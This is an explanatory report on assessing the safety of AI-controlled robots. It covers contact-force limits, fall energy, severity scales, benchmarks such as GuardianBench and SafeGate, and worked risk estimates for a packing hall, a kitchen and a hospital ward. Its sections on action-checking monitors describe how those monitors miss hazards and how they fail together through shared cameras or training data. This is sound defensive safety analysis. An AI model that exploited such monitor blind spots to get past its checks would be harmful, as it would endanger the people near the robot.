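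The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has absorbed ISO/TS 15066, according to both IBF Solutions and Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. ISO 10218-2, the second part of the standard, is for integrators.

ISO (2025) excludes much of what a general-purpose robot might do, including uses in healthcare, household products and service robots to which the public has access. It also leaves out the hazards of processing food, of handling dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal, and of places open to the public. An integrator can apply the standard to an arm in a packing hall. In a kitchen, it would cover some of the arm's movements but not the hygiene of the meal. It does not cover a robot that helps care for patients on a ward.

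### Whose pain set the limits

The limits come partly from experiments and partly from estimates. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the pain thresholds of 100 people for DGUV, and according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the results went into ISO/TS 15066. But a later report published by DGUV describes the existing limits as based on a literature survey and never verified on people.

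Both accounts are partly right. According to slides by Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, the pressure limits come from tests on the Mainz volunteers, while the force limits for blunt contact come mainly from older publications. Fraunhofer IFF has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum, which delivers a blow, and an algometer, which presses slowly, and has proposed new limits for all 29 body parts in the specification. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some regions of the body, so a single limit in those regions protects one group better than the other.

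All these experiments tested for the point where pain begins, so they can show whether a contact is acceptable, but not how bad an injury would be at three times the limit.

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 do not carry over to children. A child's body is smaller, and the robot would often hit a different part of it. An arm moving 90 centimetres above the floor would hit an adult at about the waist, where the limits allow a brief blow, but could hit a three-year-old in the face, where they do not allow one.

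They do not suit frail patients either. Later pain studies have also concentrated on healthy adults. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* accepted only adults aged 19 to 59 and excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure or a history of stroke, among many other conditions. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested 37 adults aged 19 to 32. Pain is also a poor warning for some patients. Someone with nerve damage may feel nothing while the skin tears, and a sedated patient may not pull away, which prolongs the contact. A painless push may make an unsteady patient fall and break a hip.

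A tool or load in the gripper can make the limits irrelevant. A knife tip that touches someone over one square millimetre with a force of only 5 N exerts a pressure of 500 N per square centimetre, more than three times the limit for the abdomen. Hot oil can cause severe burns even with very little force, so a robot that passed every contact test with an empty gripper could still injure someone when carrying a pan of it.

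### Energy in a collision and in a fall

Energy gives a rough idea of how much harm a moving robot could do:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A 60 kg delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, carries 30 joules (J) of kinetic energy. At 2 metres per second it carries 120 J, because doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

Someone who is free to move does not absorb all of it. ISO/TS 15066 contains a simple model in which the robot and the body part are two masses with a spring between them. For the abdomen, the body's mass is 40 kg, and the spring needs 10 N for each millimetre of compression. The energy that goes into the body depends on both masses:

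combined mass = (60 × 40) / (60 + 40) = 24 kg

energy into the body = ½ × 24 × 1² = 12 J

peak force = speed × √(combined mass × stiffness) = 1 × √(24 × 10,000) ≈ 490 N

At 1 metre per second, 12 of the robot's 30 J go into the body, and the peak force is more than twice the 220 N allowed for a brief blow. An unpadded robot would have to slow to about 0.45 metres per second to stay within the limit. If the person is standing against a wall, all 30 J can go into the body, and the peak force rises to about 775 N. Soft tissue doesn't behave exactly like a spring, so these figures can help assessors choose which contacts to measure, but they can't replace the measurements.

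A falling humanoid is a different case, because its energy comes from its weight and height. If an 80 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres, it releases

80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 700 J

This is almost six times the energy of the delivery robot at 2 metres per second. The weight is realistic, since according to Mint, the German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), and some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds.

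Only part of the 700 J would reach a person the robot struck, because the floor and the robot's joints would absorb some of it, and the robot might only clip the person with an arm as it fell. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the energy the fall itself can deliver and does not predict an injury. The robot could also come to rest on top of someone. If a quarter of its weight lay on a person's abdomen, the force would be about 196 N, well above the 110 N limit for clamping, and would continue until somebody lifted the robot off. Cutting the power can cause such a fall, so an emergency stop is more complicated for a humanoid than for a robot arm on a bench. ISO expects to publish a standard on the problem by mid-2028.

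### Harm without contact

A robot can also harm someone it never touches. In an example from *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot must carry a snack platter of meat and cheese to a balcony table in hot sunlight, where the food will spoil. The guests could get food poisoning even if the robot's every movement is gentle and accurate.

For this kind of harm, the assessor has to ask who will be affected later. If a kitchen robot handles raw chicken and then salad with the same gripper, the people exposed are those who eat the salad. There may be dozens of them, they may eat it hours later, and they are exposed even if the kitchen was empty while the robot worked. The number of portions therefore matters more than the time anyone spends near the robot.

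If a hospital robot delivers the wrong medicine, the harm depends on the drug and the patient. A missed vitamin tablet may make no difference, but a double dose of a blood thinner could kill. The assessor can't judge the harm from the share of wrong deliveries, so she needs to know which medicines the robot carries and what a mix-up between them would do. She also needs to know whether a nurse checks the label before giving the medicine, because without that check a wrong delivery is likely to reach the patient.

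A blocked exit harms people only if they need to get out while the robot is standing there. Suppose a robot blocks a fire door for one hour a week, or 0.6% of the time. If fires were unrelated to where the robot parks, it would very rarely block the door during a fire. But some robots might stop wherever they are when the fire alarm sounds or the lifts shut down, and one that happened to be in the doorway would then stay there during the evacuation. As with the jam on the packing line, the average would not show this risk.

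### Scales for severity

An assessor needs a severity scale to compare harms as different as a bruise and the poisoning of a guest. Recent research on embodied AI offers several. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of embodied AI safety (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), defines five grades, S1 to S5, adapted from a security vendor's white paper. Lu and colleagues also score severity from 1 to 5, but the same event falls at different levels on the two scales.

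| Event | Feng and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong reading with no effect on the task | S1 | 1 |
| The robot abandons a task, but moves safely | S2 | 1 or 2 |
| An unintended movement that stays within safe limits and that an operator can stop | S3 | No separate score |
| The arm breaches its safe limits and a protective stop prevents a collision | S4 | No separate score |
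| A minor cut | S4 | 3 |
| A severe but survivable burn | S5 | 4 |
| A death | S5 | 5 |

Feng and colleagues devote three of their grades to events that hurt nobody. This is useful to a developer, who wants to catch faults before they cause injuries. The upper end is too coarse for a site assessor, because a severe burn and a death get the same grade. Lu and colleagues' annotators assume that the accident happens and score its impact, so their scale has no separate grade for near misses. It separates a severe injury from a life-threatening one, but it gives costly damage to critical equipment the same grade as a severe injury. A hospital would probably not want to grade a wrecked scanner the same as a patient's broken hip.

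In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted 438 videos of household robot hazards into four severity grades, following US guidelines for recording injuries treated in hospital. The grades combine injury with economic cost, but each video has a separate label for the type of harm, which distinguishes injury from damage to the surroundings. An assessor could likewise record harm to people separately from damage to property.

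A severity scale could instead use measured force. KAN (2014), a German commission on occupational safety and standards, proposed a "harmless" class for contact below the pain threshold, with the limit set as a measured load rather than by asking whether the contact hurt. Two assessors using the same instrument should then reach the same grade, but the method works only for contact and cannot grade the harm from giving someone the wrong medicine.

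### GuardianBench's scores

GuardianBench tests whether models that process pictures and text can recognise danger before a robot acts. Each of its 1,512 household scenes comes with two ordinary instructions, one safe and one unsafe, so a model cannot judge both correctly from the picture alone. In one picture, a scented candle stands on a coffee table in a room with curtains. Lighting it on the table is safe, but lighting it and moving it to the windowsill could set the curtains on fire.

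Trained annotators scored each supposedly unsafe instruction for likelihood and severity. The likelihood score estimates the chance of an accident if the robot carries out the instruction in the visible scene, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (imminent). The severity score runs from 1 (no injury or damage) to 5 (life-threatening injury or catastrophic destruction). Lu and colleagues multiplied the two scores and discarded any instruction with a product below 9.

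Multiplying scores like these can give odd results. A small spill that is certain to happen scores 2 × 5 = 10 and counts as unsafe, while a severe injury that is very unlikely scores 4 × 2 = 8 and does not. The scale gives no basis for treating a severe injury as exactly twice as bad as a spill that someone can wipe up. When Lu and colleagues had part of the set scored again, the annotators agreed well on the final safe or unsafe label, but this does not show that they would give the same severity score.

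The likelihood score, like a conditional failure rate, applies only once the dangerous scene is present. Two kitchens could therefore have the same score of 16 for a loaded tray even if one has such a tray every day and the other once a year.

Lu and colleagues tested 16 models, the newest from late 2025, and based their main averages on 13, leaving out three related to the models that had generated the scenes. On average, the 13 models approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but recognised only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. They got both instructions right in 24.1% of scenes, and in 70% they gave the same answer to both, usually that both were safe. When a model missed a danger, its explanation usually left out the crucial detail, such as the sunlight on the balcony table.

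Some of the difficulty may come from the artificial pictures. Together, the 16 models did better on 50 real photographs, where they recognised 64.4% of the unsafe instructions and judged both instructions in the pair correctly in 49.4% of scenes. But Lu and colleagues had excluded photographs with people in them, so the test doesn't cover scenes such as a cook standing next to the pan.

One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judged 27.7% of pairs correctly before training and 90.8% after training that included a direct penalty for wrong safety verdicts. Training on the labels alone raised its score to 83.5%. The test scenes came from the same benchmark as the training scenes, so the model may have learned patterns in how the researchers wrote safe and unsafe instructions. A site relying on the 90.8% would need to test whether the model does as well on scenes of its own shelves.

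### The worst outcome or the spread of outcomes

The same spill can leave one cook with a red mark and another needing a skin graft. Lu and colleagues asked annotators to score the likely consequence. Feng and colleagues want testers to report the most severe consequence they can reproduce and to label projected worst cases separately. An assessor has to decide which of these measures of severity to use.

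Suppose that, of every 100 oil spills that reach a cook, 80 cause a light splash, 18 cause a burn that needs treatment and 2 cause severe burns. If the kitchen has ten such spills a year, a severe burn will happen about once every five years on average. An assessor who scores only the typical spill will miss these burns, and one who scores every spill as a severe burn will predict ten a year, fifty times too many.

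An assessor can name the worst credible outcome without knowing what share of incidents cause each level of injury. This is useful because those shares are hard to estimate. Nobody has records of thousands of spills by kitchen robots, so the 2% in this example is a guess. Even if 60 recorded spills included no severe burns, the true share could still be as high as about 5%. Hospital records can help identify possible injuries, but they omit those treated at home, so they make the average injury look worse than it is. Using the worst credible outcome also prevents a large number of dropped cartons from obscuring a possible death.

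But "credible" can include very unlikely outcomes. A push from almost any robot could make somebody fall and hit their head, so a cautious assessor might give the top severity grade both to a robot that carries foam and to one that carries hot oil. The scale would then not help decide which robot to fix first. Pairing the severity of the worst outcome with the likelihood of any outcome exaggerates the risk further. If two out of a hundred incidents caused severe burns, all hundred would be counted as severe burns.

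Using the spread of outcomes avoids this mistake and shows what a change would achieve. A lid on the pan might prevent most of the light splashes but few of the severe burns, which happen when the whole pan tips over. The spread also reflects differences between people. A knock that mostly bruises packers would cause more fractures among patients on a ward, even though the worst credible outcome might be the same for both groups.

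It is better to estimate the range of possible injuries, even in three rough grades of severity, and give each grade its own likelihood. The worst credible outcome should still have its own line, with the assumptions behind it, even when nobody can quantify its likelihood. For example, after a trial with cold water, the kitchen's entry might record that water reached where the cook stands in 3 of 20 spills. The projected worst case would be severe burns to the cook's face and hands, assuming a full pan of oil at 180 °C and no time to step back.

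## How much credit the site's safeguards deserve

That worst case assumes nothing protects the cook from the oil. Most sites have some safeguards, but before counting one, an assessor has to work out which of the events leading to injury it prevents and how often it would fail.

| Safeguard | How it breaks the chain | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | Keeps people out of reach | Splashes, and injuries to people who go in to clear a jam |
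| Limit on speed or force | Weakens a blow and gives people more time to move | Harm from hot or sharp loads |
| Monitored separation | Slows or stops the robot when a sensor detects someone nearby | Harm that stopping cannot prevent |
| Emergency stop | Ends a movement once somebody presses the button | Anything that happens before then |
| Network isolation | Keeps remote intruders from sending commands | Accidents, and attacks by people in the room |
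| Supervision | Lets a person notice the danger and step in | Fast events, and those the supervisor misses |
| Software that checks actions | Blocks actions that it predicts will do harm | Dangers it does not recognise |

Under monitored separation, the robot has to stop before a person comes within its reach. If she walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes half a second to detect her and stop, she covers 0.8 metres, so the sensor has to detect her at least that far outside the arm's reach. Mantis Robotics (2026) sells an arm of this type that works without a fence and adjusts its speed when its sensors detect something moving nearby. The arm can reach 90 centimetres and move at up to 10 metres per second, so its safety depends heavily on the sensors.

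### Safeguards that depend on the AI model

A steel fence works the same way whatever the AI model outputs, and so does a separate controller that cuts the motor's speed when somebody crosses a light beam. A speed limit written into the model's instructions gives much weaker protection, because the model may not follow it. If the limit is instead a setting on the robot's main computer, an intruder who controls that computer may be able to change it.

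Software that checks the model's actions may share the model's cameras or computer, or may have been trained on similar data. A dirty lens can then cause errors in both, a crash can stop both, and both may fail in a scene that neither was trained on.

Makers differ in how closely they link a robot's safety system to the system that runs its tasks. Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that stops the robot when sensor data indicate danger. According to Mint, an Nvidia director said the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often, and that the company had built software to run them together. This could prevent needless stops, but an assessor should ask which faults would disable both. Fort Robotics makes controllers that combine information from several sources, which can include sensors around the workspace. For example, a ceiling camera might show a pan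 that the robot's arm hides from its own cameras.

### The reliability a safety function needs

In machine design, a safety function is an automatic protective action, such as stopping an arm when someone opens a gate. The standard ISO 13849-1 sets out how reliable the controls that perform it must be. Designers work this out with a risk graph, which the German Social Accident Insurance's institute for occupational safety explains in a report on the standard (IFA, 2017). They assess how severe an injury could be, how much people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. The answers determine a required performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest).

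| Injury | Exposure | Level if avoidance is possible | Level if avoidance is scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, normally heals | Seldom or brief | a | b |
| Slight, normally heals | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious, normally irreversible, or death | Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Serious, normally irreversible, or death | Frequent or long | d | e |

Exposure counts as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes. Otherwise, it counts as seldom if they spend at most a twentieth of the machine's operating time there.

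Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to protect anyone.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
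| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

Suppose a kitchen needs a function that stops the arm when a cook comes within reach. Hot oil can cause irreversible burns, the cook is within reach 10% of the time, and she could hardly dodge a falling pan, so the graph requires level e. If a rail cut her time within reach to 3%, and she approached less than once every 15 minutes, level d would be enough. Mantis Robotics reports that its arm's safety functions are certified to level d, which would be enough only with the rail in place.

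The exposure question uses an average, but people are within reach much more often than usual during jobs such as clearing jams on the packing line. The assessor should answer all three questions separately for such jobs.

When judging whether a person could avoid harm, IFA counts only what the person could physically do, because any control meant to limit the harm could itself fail. A designer therefore cannot call a blow avoidable because the robot's software normally steers around people. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the standard's 2023 edition lists five factors to consider. Avoidance is scarcely possible if the danger arises too fast, if there is no space to escape, or if people cannot perceive the danger. Unskilled users and complicated operation justify that conclusion only in combination with other unfavourable factors.

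How often the triggering condition occurs has little effect on the level the graph gives. Under the 2023 edition, designers assume that the hazardous event is likely, but can lower the required level by one step if they can justify and document a low probability. The difference between a kitchen where 10% of tasks involve a trap and a packing hall where 0.1% do would therefore change the required level by at most one step. This caution makes sense for a designer who doesn't know where customers will use the machine, but a site assessor has the operational profile and should use it alongside the graph.

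A performance level also doesn't show whether an AI model can recognise danger. The failure rates describe sensors, logic and drives that stop working. The standard handles software errors through rules for development and testing, and DGUV notes that the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for AI software. A stop circuit certified to level e will almost always stop the arm when it receives the signal, but if that signal has to come from a model that doesn't recognise the loaded tray as a danger, the circuit won't receive it.

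### A monitor trained on dangerous scenes

Liu and colleagues built a monitor for the layouts in EnvTrap. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes pictures and text, on scenes paired with proposed actions and their consequences. During a task, the monitor receives the current camera image and the robot's next action. If it predicts harm, it blocks the action and the robot has to plan again.

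| Test | Hazards in dangerous scenes, without and with monitor | Success in safe scenes, without and with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of five policies | 83.4% → 7.2% | 87.1% → 82.0% |
| Physical robots, three policies combined | 82.4% → 19.5% | 59.0% → 58.3% |
| Two new kinds of task, three policies combined | 84.2% → 24.2% | 63.3% → 55.8% |

In simulation, the monitor reduced hazardous outcomes by an average of 76.3 percentage points, and between 4.3% and 10% remained, depending on the policy. On physical robots, it reduced them by 62.9 points. About one hazard in twelve remained in simulation and nearly one in four on real robots, so an assessor who used the simulated figure for a real kitchen would give the monitor far too much credit.

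With the monitor on, physical robots still caused a hazard in 35% to 50% of trials where they had to reach past an obstacle. A site with crowded shelves should use that range instead of the 19.5% average.

The two new tasks tested whether the monitor could handle hazards absent from its training data. In one, opening a drawer made an object fall from a gap, and in the other, a door swung into something. The number of hazards dropped from 101 to 29 in 120 trials, so the monitor had learned more than a list of familiar scenes. But its training data had also included doors hitting nearby objects, and two tasks are a small sample.

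Checking an action took 158 to 171 milliseconds. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels about 17 centimetres in that time. Liu and colleagues write that the check comes before any irreversible action, but also that the robot acts while the monitor predicts. A buyer should find out whether the arm waits for the result, because a pull on a loaded tray can become irreversible within a few centimetres.

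Even the best simulated result leaves many more hazards than a conventional safety function would allow. Suppose a kitchen robot works ten hours a day and meets one loaded tray a day. If it still causes a hazard with 4.3% of those trays, the rate is 0.0043 hazards per hour, which is 43 times the highest failure rate allowed at level a. The comparison is rough, because the standard counts failures of the protective controls, not spills. Even so, the monitor can't replace a guard, although it can reduce spills.

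### Checking a task before it starts

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which starts with the whole request rather than judging one action at a time, as EnvTrap's monitor does. A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person being served and a list of what the robot can do. It then checks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person's condition. For example, "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" is a more dangerous request if the daughter is three years old.

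SafeGate matches the hazards to templates that people wrote in advance, then applies fixed rules. It rejects a request if it finds a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, and asks for help if important information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise it approves the task and lists conditions that must hold, some throughout the task and others only before a particular action. A separate program checks the robot's plan against this list, and the robot halts if a condition fails during the task.

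Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 written tasks. It accepted 77 of 83 safe tasks (92.8%) and none of 100 unsafe ones. Two earlier systems based on safety constraints accepted 26 and 39 of the unsafe tasks. GPT-4o with a simple safety prompt also accepted no unsafe tasks, but accepted only 51.8% of the safe ones. Zero out of 100 is a good result, though the true rate of accepting unsafe tasks could still be as high as about 3%.

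SafeGate did less well on ambiguous tasks, where the right response was to ask a question. It asked for clarification on only 28.3% of them, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone. Obi and colleagues say SafeGate could resolve some of these tasks by reasoning, but concede that its handling of ambiguous tasks needs more work. On a hospital ward, where a robot may not know whether a patient can swallow or sit up, asking too rarely would be a serious weakness.

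SafeGate blocked all 30 dangerous tasks in simulated household scenarios, while one of the earlier systems approved 28 of them. The scenarios included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have got the same score. The team describes its trials on a real robot only in general terms, without failure rates.

The main test also gave SafeGate a written description of each scene. In a kitchen, something would have to produce that description, and if it left out the pan on the tray, SafeGate's check would not account for the pan. The check would also miss a pan placed on the tray afterwards.

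A site trial should count false alarms as well as missed dangers. SafeGate held up six of the 83 safe tasks, or about 7%. At that rate, a kitchen robot that fetches ten trays a day would average less than one interruption a day, but a packing robot with 2,000 daily tasks would average about 145. Staff would soon look for a way to switch SafeGate off. Under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, designers are to minimise people's motivation to defeat safety functions.

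### When two safeguards fail together

Using two monitors seems an obvious way to catch more dangers. Suppose each misses 10% of unsafe actions. The chance that both miss the same one is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If two monitors each miss 10% of unsafe actions and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of unsafe actions, or 10 out of 1,000. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, both will miss 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%, or 50 out of 1,000. If they miss exactly the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing and 100 out of 1,000 get through.

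The assessor can measure how often both monitors miss the same danger by running them on the same staged scenes, which separate tests would not reveal. If both miss the same 10 dangers out of 200, the Wilson interval for their joint miss rate runs from about 2.7% to 9%. This excludes the 1% expected if the monitors failed independently.

A camera fault can make both fail. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what two VLAs do when a camera goes black or keeps sending the same image. In simulation, they cut off the robot's wrist camera from the start of the task. The table gives their results for one model, π0.5, over 150 trials in each condition.

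| Wrist camera | Task success | Moved another object by more than 2 cm | Pressed with over 100 N for at least five time steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% |

Freezing the wrist camera's picture led to much more forceful contact. The robot's commands at first closely resembled its normal ones, then diverged as the picture became more out of date. Suh and colleagues didn't test a safety monitor, but one that relied on the same frozen picture could approve an action because both the action and the scene looked ordinary. Simple software can detect a black picture more easily than a frozen one, which requires checking whether new images are still arriving.

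In a small test, a real robot arm completed nine of ten tasks with its overhead view blacked out, but in two of those nine it touched something it should not have. A supervisor who checked only whether tasks were finished would have missed both contacts.

Machinery engineers already plan for shared failures. IFA lists dirt, overheating and short circuits among the causes that can disable both channels of a duplicated control system. Under ISO 13849-1, measures against such causes earn points, and a duplicated system needs at least 65 out of 100. An assessor could similarly ask whether two AI monitors use different cameras, power supplies and computers, and whether their developers trained them on different data. Even models from different firms may have learned from largely the same web images.

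A physical safeguard is often a better second layer than another model. For example, a rack that leaves no room for a pan on top of a tray still works when the camera freezes.

### People as safeguards

For an emergency stop to work, a supervisor has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button, and then the robot has to stop. Suppose this takes 1.5 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second would travel up to 75 centimetres in that time. A pan takes only about 0.4 seconds to fall from a 90-centimetre bench to the floor, so the emergency stop deserves no credit once the pan has started to fall. It may deserve credit against a delivery robot rolling slowly towards someone.

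IFA treats emergency stops as a complementary measure, for when guards have failed or someone has bypassed them. An assessor should therefore not accept an emergency stop as a substitute for guards.

A supervisor's attention is harder to measure than her reaction time. The volunteers who recognised 96% of EnvTrap's dangerous scenes were looking for hazards in still pictures, half of which contained one. A supervisor in the packing hall would encounter about two traps in 2,000 tasks a day. If she also watched three other robots and divided her time equally, she would be watching each one only a quarter of the time. Testing her with a few staged traps during an ordinary shift would be fairer than assuming that she will catch 96%.

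Supervision works better when the person has to act before the robot does. If a cook must check each tray and press a button before the robot can fetch it, her reaction time no longer matters. But she may start pressing the button without looking, especially if the trays are nearly always clear.

People's ability to get out of the robot's way also varies greatly between sites. A packer who is used to working near the robot can step back. A patient in bed may see an arm coming but be unable to move away, and a sedated patient may not see it. A small child may run towards the robot because its warning light looks interesting. For these patients and small children, the assessor should treat avoidance as scarcely possible, even if a healthy adult could easily avoid the same movement.

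Slow movement helps only people who can use the extra time. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed, a robot takes two seconds to cover the last metre. An adult can walk away in that time, but a patient attached to a drip probably cannot. A limit on force would help her more, because it works even if she stays where she is.

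### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is normally the safest thing a robot arm can do, but not always. An arm that has pinned someone against a wall may keep pressing after it stops. IFA gives the example of a paper-cutting machine in which springs move the knife and clamp back so that a trapped person can get free. An arm that loses power while holding a heavy pan may drop it or sink under the weight. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 therefore calls for designers to specify how a machine behaves when its energy supply fails, and they may need to add mechanical brakes.

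A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told Mint that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Speed limits do little to reduce this risk, because an 80 kg robot walking at 0.5 metres per second has only 10 joules of kinetic energy, while a fall can release about 700. On a ward, an emergency stop that cuts the power could cause a worse injury than the movement it was meant to interrupt.

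Neura Robotics says its humanoid first tries to recover its balance if, for example, a knee joint stops responding. If it can't, it is designed to collapse onto itself instead of toppling over. A total loss of power would be harder to handle, because the robot couldn't control its fall. Dexmate's robot has wheels instead of legs, with the battery and electronics in the base to keep the weight low. Cobot also uses wheels, and says its robots move at walking speed and have limited grip strength. For a hospital that doesn't need a robot to climb stairs, wheels remove most of the risk of a fall, although a wheeled robot can still tip over on a ramp or when it reaches too far with a heavy load.

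ISO expects to publish ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, by mid-2028. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early version that experts are still reviewing. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that humanoids are expected to leave their cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028, which may be before the standard is published.

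Even the finished standard will not cover every site. It applies to industrial environments, which ISO defines in a related draft as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A hospital ward full of visitors probably would not qualify. A restaurant kitchen might qualify, but the planned European version does not cover specific hygiene requirements or dangerous loads such as molten metal, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. An assessor at such a site will have to ask the maker how the robot falls and keep people out of the area where it could land.

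### Four conditions for credit

A safeguard deserves credit if it is present at the site, works against the trigger in question, has passed a check there and receives regular maintenance. If it fails any of these conditions, the assessor should estimate the risk as if the safeguard did not exist. The table shows how these conditions apply to accidental spills in the kitchen.

| Safeguard | What the assessor finds | Credit against spills |
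|---|---|---|
| Firewall | It works, but has no effect on where cooks put their pans | None |
| Emergency stop on the wall | The pan lands before anyone can press it | None |
| Monitor with good laboratory results | Nobody has tried it with this bench and camera | None until a site trial |
| Rack with no room for a pan on top of a tray | Tried with the kitchen's own pans, and inspected every week | Full, for trays in that rack |

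The firewall may deserve credit in the estimate for attacks. The rack has no effect on a tray a cook has left on the bench.

A safeguard that passes every test can still fail. Suppose the monitor blocks the robot in all 20 staged trials with a pan of cold water. Its true miss rate could be as high as 14%. If the robot would otherwise spill a pan on four working days in five, the monitor might let through a spill about every nine working days. The assessor should use the 14% figure until there are more trials.

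Maintenance matters because safeguards wear out. IFA notes that worn parts can lengthen the time a machine needs to stop. If an arm's stopping time rises from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, a person walking towards it gets another 32 centimetres closer before it stops. A separation distance that was adequate at installation may then be too short, even though the sensor still works.

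## One test result, different risk judgements

Once an assessor has a figure for each link between a loaded tray and a burned cook, she can multiply them to estimate how often one weakness will hurt someone in ordinary use:

harmful events a year = N × q × v × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of tasks a year, q is the share of tasks with the triggering condition present, and v is the conditional failure rate. e is the chance that someone is in reach when the robot acts unsafely, and c is the chance that the person or a safeguard then prevents the harm. Attacks need a separate estimate because an attacker can choose when to attack.

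### Three sites

Suppose a developer tests a robot arm and finds that it pulls objects out from under whatever rests on them in 48 of 60 trials, so v is 0.8. A packing firm, a restaurant and a hospital each buy one. The figures in the table are made up. The restaurant's kitchen is busier than the one in earlier examples, but a smaller share of its trays are loaded.

| | Foam packing | Kitchen | Hospital ward |
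|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year (N) | 200,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with something on top (q) | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Conditional failure rate (v) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Someone in reach (e) | 2% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of avoidance (c) | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Harm | A bump from a foam block | Burns and cuts | Bruises, possibly fractures |

The formula gives

foam packing: 200,000 × 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.6 harmful events a year

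kitchen: 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 24

ward: 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 7.2

The packing hall and the kitchen each have 160 unsafe actions a year, because the hall's arm does ten times as many tasks but meets the trigger a tenth as often per task. The kitchen has 15 times as many harmful events as the hall only because people there are within reach 15 times as often. On the ward, the arm acts unsafely 16 times a year, but a patient is beside it half of those times, and few patients can get out of the way of a falling monitor.

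A barrier that keeps cooks away while the arm moves might reduce e from 30% to 1%. If it deserves full credit as a safeguard, the kitchen's figure falls to 0.8 harmful events a year. To achieve the same by retraining the model, the developer would have to cut the failure rate from 80% to about 2.7%, and demonstrating that would take more than 100 trials without a failure. A barrier would not suit the ward, where the robot has to reach patients. The hospital could instead have staff clear the bedside table before they call the robot, or fix heavy equipment to the wall.

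The kitchen with a barrier has half as many harmful events as the packing hall, yet nobody would call it safer. The assessor therefore has to break each total down by severity. Suppose that in the kitchen, as with the oil spills in the earlier example, 80% of injuries are light, 18% need treatment and 2% are severe. On the ward, suppose 80% are light bruises, 15% need treatment and 5% are fractures.

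| Harmful events a year | Light | Needing treatment | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam packing | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 19.2 | 4.3 | 0.48 |
| Kitchen with barrier | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.016 |
| Ward | 5.8 | 1.1 | 0.36 |

Without the barrier, the kitchen has more than three times as many harmful events as the ward, but its count of severe events is only a third higher. With the barrier, the ward has over 20 times as many severe events as the kitchen.

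### Which uncertainty matters

By the Wilson formula, 48 unsafe actions in 60 trials are consistent with a failure rate of 68% to 88%. Across that range, the kitchen without a barrier would have 20 to 26 harmful events a year. The assessor may be much less sure what share of trays are loaded. If it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, the estimate runs from 7 to 72 events a year.

If the laboratory's rate holds equally well at all three sites, uncertainty about v doesn't affect their order, because it moves all the estimates up or down together. An error in q can change the order. If loaded trays are ten times rarer in the kitchen than the assessor thought, the kitchen has 2.4 harmful events a year, a third of the ward's figure.

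If an observer watched 1,000 tasks in the kitchen and saw ten loaded trays, q would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%, which narrows the estimate to between 13 and 44 harmful events.

### Speed and access in a vehicle depot

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, March 2026) describes a depot where a central computer steers driverless delivery vans between drop-off lanes, washing bays, chargers and loading docks, using sensors that cover the whole floor. The paper rates this one design at two speeds, and with and without restrictions on who may walk among the vans.

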